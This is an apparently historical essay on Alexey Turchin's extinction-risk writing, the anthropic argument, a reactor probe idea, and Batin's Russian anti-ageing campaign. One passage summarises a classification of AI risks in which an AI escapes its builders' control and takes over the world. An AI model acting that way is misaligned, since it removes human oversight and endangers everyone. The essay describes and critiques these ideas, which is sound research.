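Turchin thought that we are probably alone in the visible universe. He supposed that no more than about one star in 10<sup>30</sup> gives rise to intelligent life, though he supported this only by analogy with other very small fractions, such as his brain's share of the solar system's mass. Being alone would protect us from SETI attacks, but he did not find it reassuring, because an empty sky might mean that technological civilisations always die out or that cosmic catastrophes are more common than we think.

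Turchin took up the second possibility in an essay on natural disasters. A Russian version appeared in the works of the Institute of System Analysis of the Russian Academy of Sciences. The English version, *Why antropic principle stops to defend us*, lists his affiliation as the Russian Transhumanist Movement. The anthropic principle is the observation that we can only find ourselves where and when observers can exist. Our past was therefore bound to look survivable, whatever the odds were, but the principle gives no such guarantee about our future.

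Tegmark and Bostrom had explained in the translated article that a long safe history is weak evidence that disasters are rare. Turchin drew a further conclusion, which he considered the most important, that because intelligent life is very rare, some of the conditions it depends on may be close to the limits of their stability. A small disturbance from human activity could then start a catastrophic process within this century, even if those conditions would naturally have lasted for a long time.

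Suppose half of all sturdy planets stay habitable long enough for intelligent life, but only 1 per cent of fragile ones do. If there are a thousand fragile planets for every sturdy one, twenty fragile planets survive for every sturdy one that does, and 95 per cent of the surviving planets are fragile. The inhabitants of every surviving planet would look back on billions of quiet years. But if the two kinds are equally common, only 2 per cent of the survivors are fragile. The argument therefore depends on how common fragile planets are, which nobody knows.

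The rarity of intelligent life does not settle this, because it may be rare for some other reason. A reader made a similar objection to *A pin and a balloon*, Turchin's later version of the argument. The reader argued that a strong selection effect would make our existence far less likely than it needs to be to explain the absence of visible aliens. If life hardly ever gets started, there is even less reason to think that many catastrophes could have wiped it out on Earth.

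The reply was that a weak effect is enough. If the effect hides only a few orders of magnitude of danger, Earth might have hundreds of millions of years left instead of billions. The natural risk in any one century would still be only around one in a few million, but the planet would be much more vulnerable to new kinds of disturbance. This answers the complaint about numbers, but not the point about the origin of life. The essay gives a reason to be careful with systems that people have never disturbed, but it does not show that any particular system is about to fail.

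### The geologist and the probe

While working on the book, Turchin asked Aranovich, a geologist and family friend, to review it. He tells the story in *A map typology of human extinction risks*, a later post on the forum LessWrong. They talked about Stevenson's probe, a hypothetical drop of at least 60,000 tons of molten iron that would melt its way down to the Earth's core and carry scientific instruments with it. Milan Ćirković had argued against the idea because he thought the probe would leave a molten channel behind it, through which the pressure in the core might force material upwards. The escaping gases could then change the whole atmosphere and kill all life on Earth.

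Turchin thought the iron probe was practically impossible. But Aranovich told him that his institute had designed a simpler and cheaper one, a nuclear reactor that would melt through the mantle at 1,000 kilometres a month. At that speed it would reach the core in about three months. The institute kept the details secret and had no money to build the probe. Turchin advised against ever building it, because he thought it could become the cheapest and most effective doomsday weapon and a means of blackmailing the world.

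Turchin is the only source for this conversation, and he gives no calculation of whether the channel would stay open or how much gas would escape. He warned of the danger without showing that it was physically possible. He also considered whether publishing the story was itself dangerous and decided it was not, because the film *The China Syndrome* had already suggested something similar.

He was most surprised by how easily he had found out. If a family friend with no connection to extinction research knew a new way to destroy humanity, without fully recognising it as one, scientists in other fields probably knew many more. That inference is reasonable even if the probe would be harmless.

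Turchin then compiled a list of about 100 extinction risks, though he admitted that not all of them were dangerous. He arranged them in a table by mechanism and by the historical period in which they could happen, and graded them as main, possible or hypothetical. He hoped the table would help predict new risks, as the periodic table had helped chemists predict new elements. The comparison makes his method look better than it is, because chemists found an order that exists in nature, while Turchin chose his own categories. An empty cell in his table might only mean that the categories do not fit together.

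Turchin asked readers to send him any risks he had missed, privately if an idea was too dangerous to publish. He had paid prizes for improvements to an earlier map of ways to prevent extinction, but offered none this time because he did not want people to be too creative in thinking up new dangers.

No published review of the 2008 book is known, and the closest substitute is the criticism of this later table. One reader complained that it mixed human extinction with the collapse of civilisation, included things that merely sound bad, such as fascism, and left out voluntary extinction. Turchin replied that only extinction was meant to count, but that collapse and dangerous ideologies make extinction more likely. He promised to move them to a separate row of "second level risks". His reply fits his interest in how risks interact, but its reasoning makes it hard to exclude anything harmful from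 the table.

Another reader asked where the probabilities for 2030 and 2050 came from. Turchin answered that they were "more or less arbitrary". Nobody can measure how often an event happens if it can happen only once and leaves no observers, so he used the numbers to show that the risks were high and growing, with a total of around 50 per cent. He said this matched other authors' estimates, and cited the philosopher John Leslie's 30 per cent over 200 years and the astronomer Martin Rees's 50 per cent over 100 years. Leslie's estimate was actually for the next five centuries.

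These two estimates disagree. At a constant rate, 30 per cent over five centuries is about 7 per cent per century, a seventh of Rees's figure. Rees was also estimating whether our present civilisation would survive the century, not whether humanity would, so the total repeats the confusion that the first reader had complained about.

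## Immortality or catastrophe: 2009 to 2012 and what followed

Turchin's work on extinction soon became part of a campaign against ageing. In 2010 he began working in Moscow for the Science for Life Extension Foundation, according to the Arch Mission Foundation's short profile *Alexey Turchin*. Mikhail Batin had founded Science for Life Extension in 2008, and Medvedev reportedly worked there in its first two years. Batin was a businessman from Kostroma, a region north-east of Moscow, where he had sat in the regional parliament and led the trade union federation. He was an ally of the RTM and admired the Russian cosmists, though their tradition is hard to find in the RTM's founding texts.

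### Batin's campaign

Batin had already made his case in a popular book of 2007, *Лекарства от старости* ("Cures for Ageing"), which the Russian transhumanists put on their website. Its blurb appeals to fear of national decline. Russian men lived to 58 on average and women to 72, about 15 years less than other Europeans, and the UN thought the population might shrink by 20 per cent by 2020, though it stayed roughly level. The gap in life expectancy is a poor reason to study ageing, because other Europeans lived longer without a cure for it. Drink, heart disease and accidents were killing many Russians in middle age, and ordinary public health measures can reduce all three.

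The foundation looked for influential allies. *News from 'Science for Life Extension' Foundation* (2009) describes a charity evening in Moscow on 17 April 2009 with the slogan "Aging -- not a destiny!" The guests included politicians, businessmen and designers. According to *A Science For Life Extension Foundation Meeting*, a post on Fight Aging!, a website that promotes longevity research, the organisers wanted to convince them that science could defeat ageing in the foreseeable future and then recruit them as supporters. Batin's most important plan was an interdisciplinary research programme called "Science against Aging".

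Fight Aging!'s *Science Against Aging* quotes from the research plan, which cites a 2008 poll in which 78 per cent of Russians said they never wanted to age. The planners also took the demand for fitness and anti-ageing services as a sign that a growing number of people wanted longer lives. But one poll cannot show a trend, and many people dislike getting old without wanting to live to 200 or to pay for research that might let them.

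In July 2012 Batin and his foundation helped to start a political party in Moscow devoted to longevity, the first of its kind. By then they were competing for public attention with Dmitry Itskov, a richer man who had made his money in internet media. In 2011 he had launched the 2045 Initiative, which aimed to move human minds into artificial bodies. He planned a thought-controlled robot by about 2020, a machine body for a transplanted human brain by 2025, an artificial brain that could receive a human personality by 2035, and a body made of light by 2045. Paralysed people have since moved robot arms through brain implants, which is part of the first step, but nobody has transplanted a human brain into a machine.

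### *Футурология*

Batin and Turchin (2012) joined the two causes in *Футурология. XXI век: бессмертие или глобальная катастрофа* (short English title *Futurology. XXI Century*), a large-format hardback of 263 pages. The publisher dates it to 2012, though some copies have 2013. They present physical immortality or global catastrophe as the main dilemma of the future, and think humanity might choose between them in this century. They hold every reader responsible for which of the two happens.

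They base their forecasts on historical patterns, social trends and advances in technology. These sources are common in futurology but least useful for predicting the two outcomes in the title. No society has ever abolished death and humans have never gone extinct, so history contains no pattern that leads to either outcome. The articles Turchin had translated explain why we can infer little from the absence of past human extinction. Of the three sources, only technology bears directly on either outcome, and its trends show what people may become able to do but not which of those things will happen first.

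Rapid technological advance, the reason given for the dilemma, explains why both outcomes might become possible, but not why everything in between should become impossible. For example, medicine might add twenty years to life and then stall, or a war might kill hundreds of millions without stopping research.

How much is being assumed becomes clearer with numbers. Suppose that in each year there is a chance *a* that someone defeats ageing and a chance *c* of a global catastrophe. The chance that neither has happened after *T* years is

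(1 − *a* − *c*)<sup>*T*</sup>.

If *a* and *c* are both 1 per cent, the chance of going the 88 years from 2012 to 2100 with neither is 17 per cent. If both are half a per cent, it is 41 per cent. For the chance to fall below 5 per cent, *a* and *c* must add up to more than 3 per cent every year. That is a possible but strong claim about how fast medicine will advance and how dangerous new weapons will be, and rapid progress in general is not enough to establish it.

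A catastrophe could still follow immortality, which is the best reason for having a single campaign for immortality and against extinction. If the risk of extinction were 50 per cent a century, a person who never aged and never had an accident would still live only about 144 more years on average. Most people who freeze their relatives presumably want them to live longer than that, and anyone who wants to live for thousands of years has a selfish reason to care about extinction.

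The connection is weaker in the other direction. People who expect to see the year 2500 might take more care of the world, but curing ageing would not by itself prevent an engineered epidemic, and the biotechnology and AI that might cure it could also make a catastrophe easier to cause. The two goals can conflict, because developing these technologies slowly is safer but means more people die before ageing is cured.

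Bostrom had already dealt with this conflict in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Elsewhere he used a figure of 150,000 deaths a day, which comes to about 55 million deaths for each year the cure is delayed, on the generous assumption that it would have prevented all of them. There were about 7 billion people in 2012, so one percentage point of extinction risk equalled 70 million expected deaths. For someone who cares only about people now alive, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 of a point. Bostrom calculated that if future generations count as well, lowering the risk by one point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

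Presenting the future as a choice between immortality and catastrophe hides this trade-off, because every step towards immortality then looks like a step away from catastrophe. The choice works better as an appeal than as a forecast. Batin and Turchin wrote the book to push readers to act for the good outcome, with practical steps they could already take, and a choice between two endings does that better than a range of probabilities.

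### From the Russian books to English articles

*Structure of the Global Catastrophe* also appeared in English, through the self-publishing company Lulu. The Future of Humanity Institute lists Turchin's English edition under 2008, but that year is uncertain because the institute may have copied it from the Russian original, which came out in 2008.

Turchin thought his attempts to translate the book had not worked well, and he began turning its content into articles instead. Meanwhile, others were publishing on the book's central idea in English. Turchin points to Bruce Tonn and Donald MacGregor, whose "A Singular Chain of Events" (2009) imagines a series of disasters that ends in extinction, and to Seth Baum's work on double catastrophes. In Baum's main example, a disaster interrupts a programme to cool the planet artificially, and sudden warming then hits the survivors. Turchin had published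 the idea before them, but in Russian, which few researchers on the subject could read.

His best-known English article on AI is *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), written with David Denkenberger, an engineer who studies how to feed people after a disaster. They sort the dangers by how powerful the AI has become:

- **Before it can improve itself**, an AI may be dangerous as a tool or a weapon, for example in the hands of someone designing a virus.
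- **While it is rapidly improving itself**, it may do damage in escaping from its builders' control.
- **After it has taken over the world**, it may pursue goals that are plainly bad for people, or goals that its builders meant to be good but got wrong. It may also break down and take everything that depends on it with it.

The second and third stages are still recognisably Yudkowsky's, and they cover most of what Turchin had written about AI in 2008. The first is the main addition, because in it an AI can cause a catastrophe without being more intelligent than people. The article keeps the Russian work's habit of cataloguing every known danger. Turchin and Denkenberger found several dozen scenarios and concluded that no single simple solution can make AI safe. The conclusion may be right, but the length of the list does not prove it, because one precaution might block twenty scenarios at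 once and some of the listed scenarios may be unlikely.

*Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension* (2017), by Batin, Turchin, Denkenberger and two others, develops the hopeful half of *Футурология*. It goes through almost the same stages of AI as the article on the dangers and describes what AI could do against death at each. Present-day AI could look for combinations of drugs that slow ageing, keeping people alive until better AI arrives. AI at about the human level could monitor each person's health from inside the body. A superintelligence might copy minds into computers. Together, the two articles make a better case than the book's choice between immortality and catastrophe, because the same AI appears at the same stage as both the cure and the danger.

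#### Plan A and plan B

Turchin also tried to organise the ways of preventing a catastrophe. On the Lifeboat Foundation site he writes that there are many such ideas but that nobody has structured them, which makes it hard to choose the right ones or carry them out in the right order. His plan A is to prevent the catastrophe, and his plan B is to survive it if plan A fails. Both have the same five stages: analysis, planning, funding, low-level realisation and high-level realisation. This gives a table of ten cells, and every proposal should fit into one of them. For instance, a study of how diseases spread between continents would go under the analysis stage of plan A, and raising money for a shelter on a remote island would go under the funding stage of plan B.

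Here he extends the approach of his 2008 book from the structure of the catastrophe to the structure of the defence. The table is useful for finding neglected work, such as a plan that everyone has analysed and nobody has funded. It is less useful for deciding how much to spend on each plan. If plan A fails one time in five and plan B then fails half the time, the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, and halving the failure rate of the shelters would reduce it to 5 per cent. But that holds only for disasters that a shelter can keep out. A hostile superintelligence, the danger that worried Yudkowsky most, could search for the survivors, so plan B adds very little protection against it.

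Turchin uses the same scheme for the death of a single person. The Mormon Transhumanist Association calls it a multilevel strategy for immortality. Plan A is to defeat ageing, and plan B is cryonics, in case plan A comes too late. Plan C is "digital immortality", which means recording enough about a person for a future AI to reconstruct them. Plan D relies on the universe being so large that a copy of the person survives somewhere in it. Each plan is less convincing than the one before. Even a perfect reconstruction under plan C might only be somebody else with the same memories, and plan D requires no action.

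He has put most of his effort into plan C. He founded a startup, Digital Immortality Now, to collect the data, and in 2024 he and Roman Sitelew described an early attempt to use it, which they call "sideloading". They write a book-length description of a living person and give it to a language model, which answers as that person would. The person corrects the answers, which improves the description.

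In another 2018 article, Turchin and Denkenberger extended plan C to the whole species. They suggest that if humanity dies out, records and DNA samples buried on the Moon might allow a later civilisation on Earth to bring people back. The store would have to last about 100 million years and be surrounded by a pattern of trenches or craters large enough to attract attention. The chance of success must be tiny, since it depends on another intelligent species evolving here and wanting to revive us. But under this proposal immortality and catastrophe are no longer alternatives, as they are in the title of *Футурология*, because immortality could still be attempted after the catastrophe. The proposal is also surprisingly close to Fedorov's common cause of raising the dead.

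### Readers in Russia

While Turchin began writing in English, a small audience for existential risk formed in Russia. Around 2013, Moscow had its first meeting on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts human extinction among the most important problems. A Russian LessWrong site offers translations of essays from the English forum. A large commercial publisher released Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in Russian in 2016, so Russian readers no longer needed the transhumanists' websites to read him.

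Many of these readers did not need translations. In 2019 Turchin, who had been translating foreign ideas about extinction for Russians a dozen years earlier, started a newsletter for foreigners about Russian news that bears on global risks. He wrote it in English and explained that 90 per cent of his Russian friends could read English and that they probably knew most of the news from Russian media anyway.

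It is much less clear that his books reached Russian philosophers. Никифоров (2021), in *Какое будущее ждет человечество?* ("What Future Awaits Humanity?"), takes his scenarios from the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama, the Club of Rome, known since the 1970s for warning about the limits to growth, and the transhumanists as a group. He seems to be debating Western authors more than a Moscow predecessor, although one article is not much to judge by. Никифоров, a senior researcher at the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, objects that all these scenarios are centred on Europe and argues that all of them, including the transhumanist one, end in the ruin of humanity. Batin and Turchin had offered the transhumanist future as the way to escape catastrophe, but a reader who wants people to remain human would see it as another catastrophe. Bostrom's category of "crunches"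 had raised the same disagreement about values.

The campaign against ageing has found more support than the work on extinction. Batin now runs Open Longevity, a non-profit he founded with Anastasia Egorova, which stresses complete transparency in ageing research, according to *Building Support for the War Against Aging*. The Russian state has also become interested. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Stopping the clock* (2025) calculated that the state-run Russian Science Foundation has funded six times as many anti-ageing projects since 2021 as in the previous five years. The earlier funding was small, totalling €215,000 by a conservative estimate, or about €43,000 a year, while a single grant in 2025 was worth between €41,000 and €71,700 a year. There is no evidence that Batin's campaign caused the increase, and an ageing population would give any government its own reasons to fund such research.
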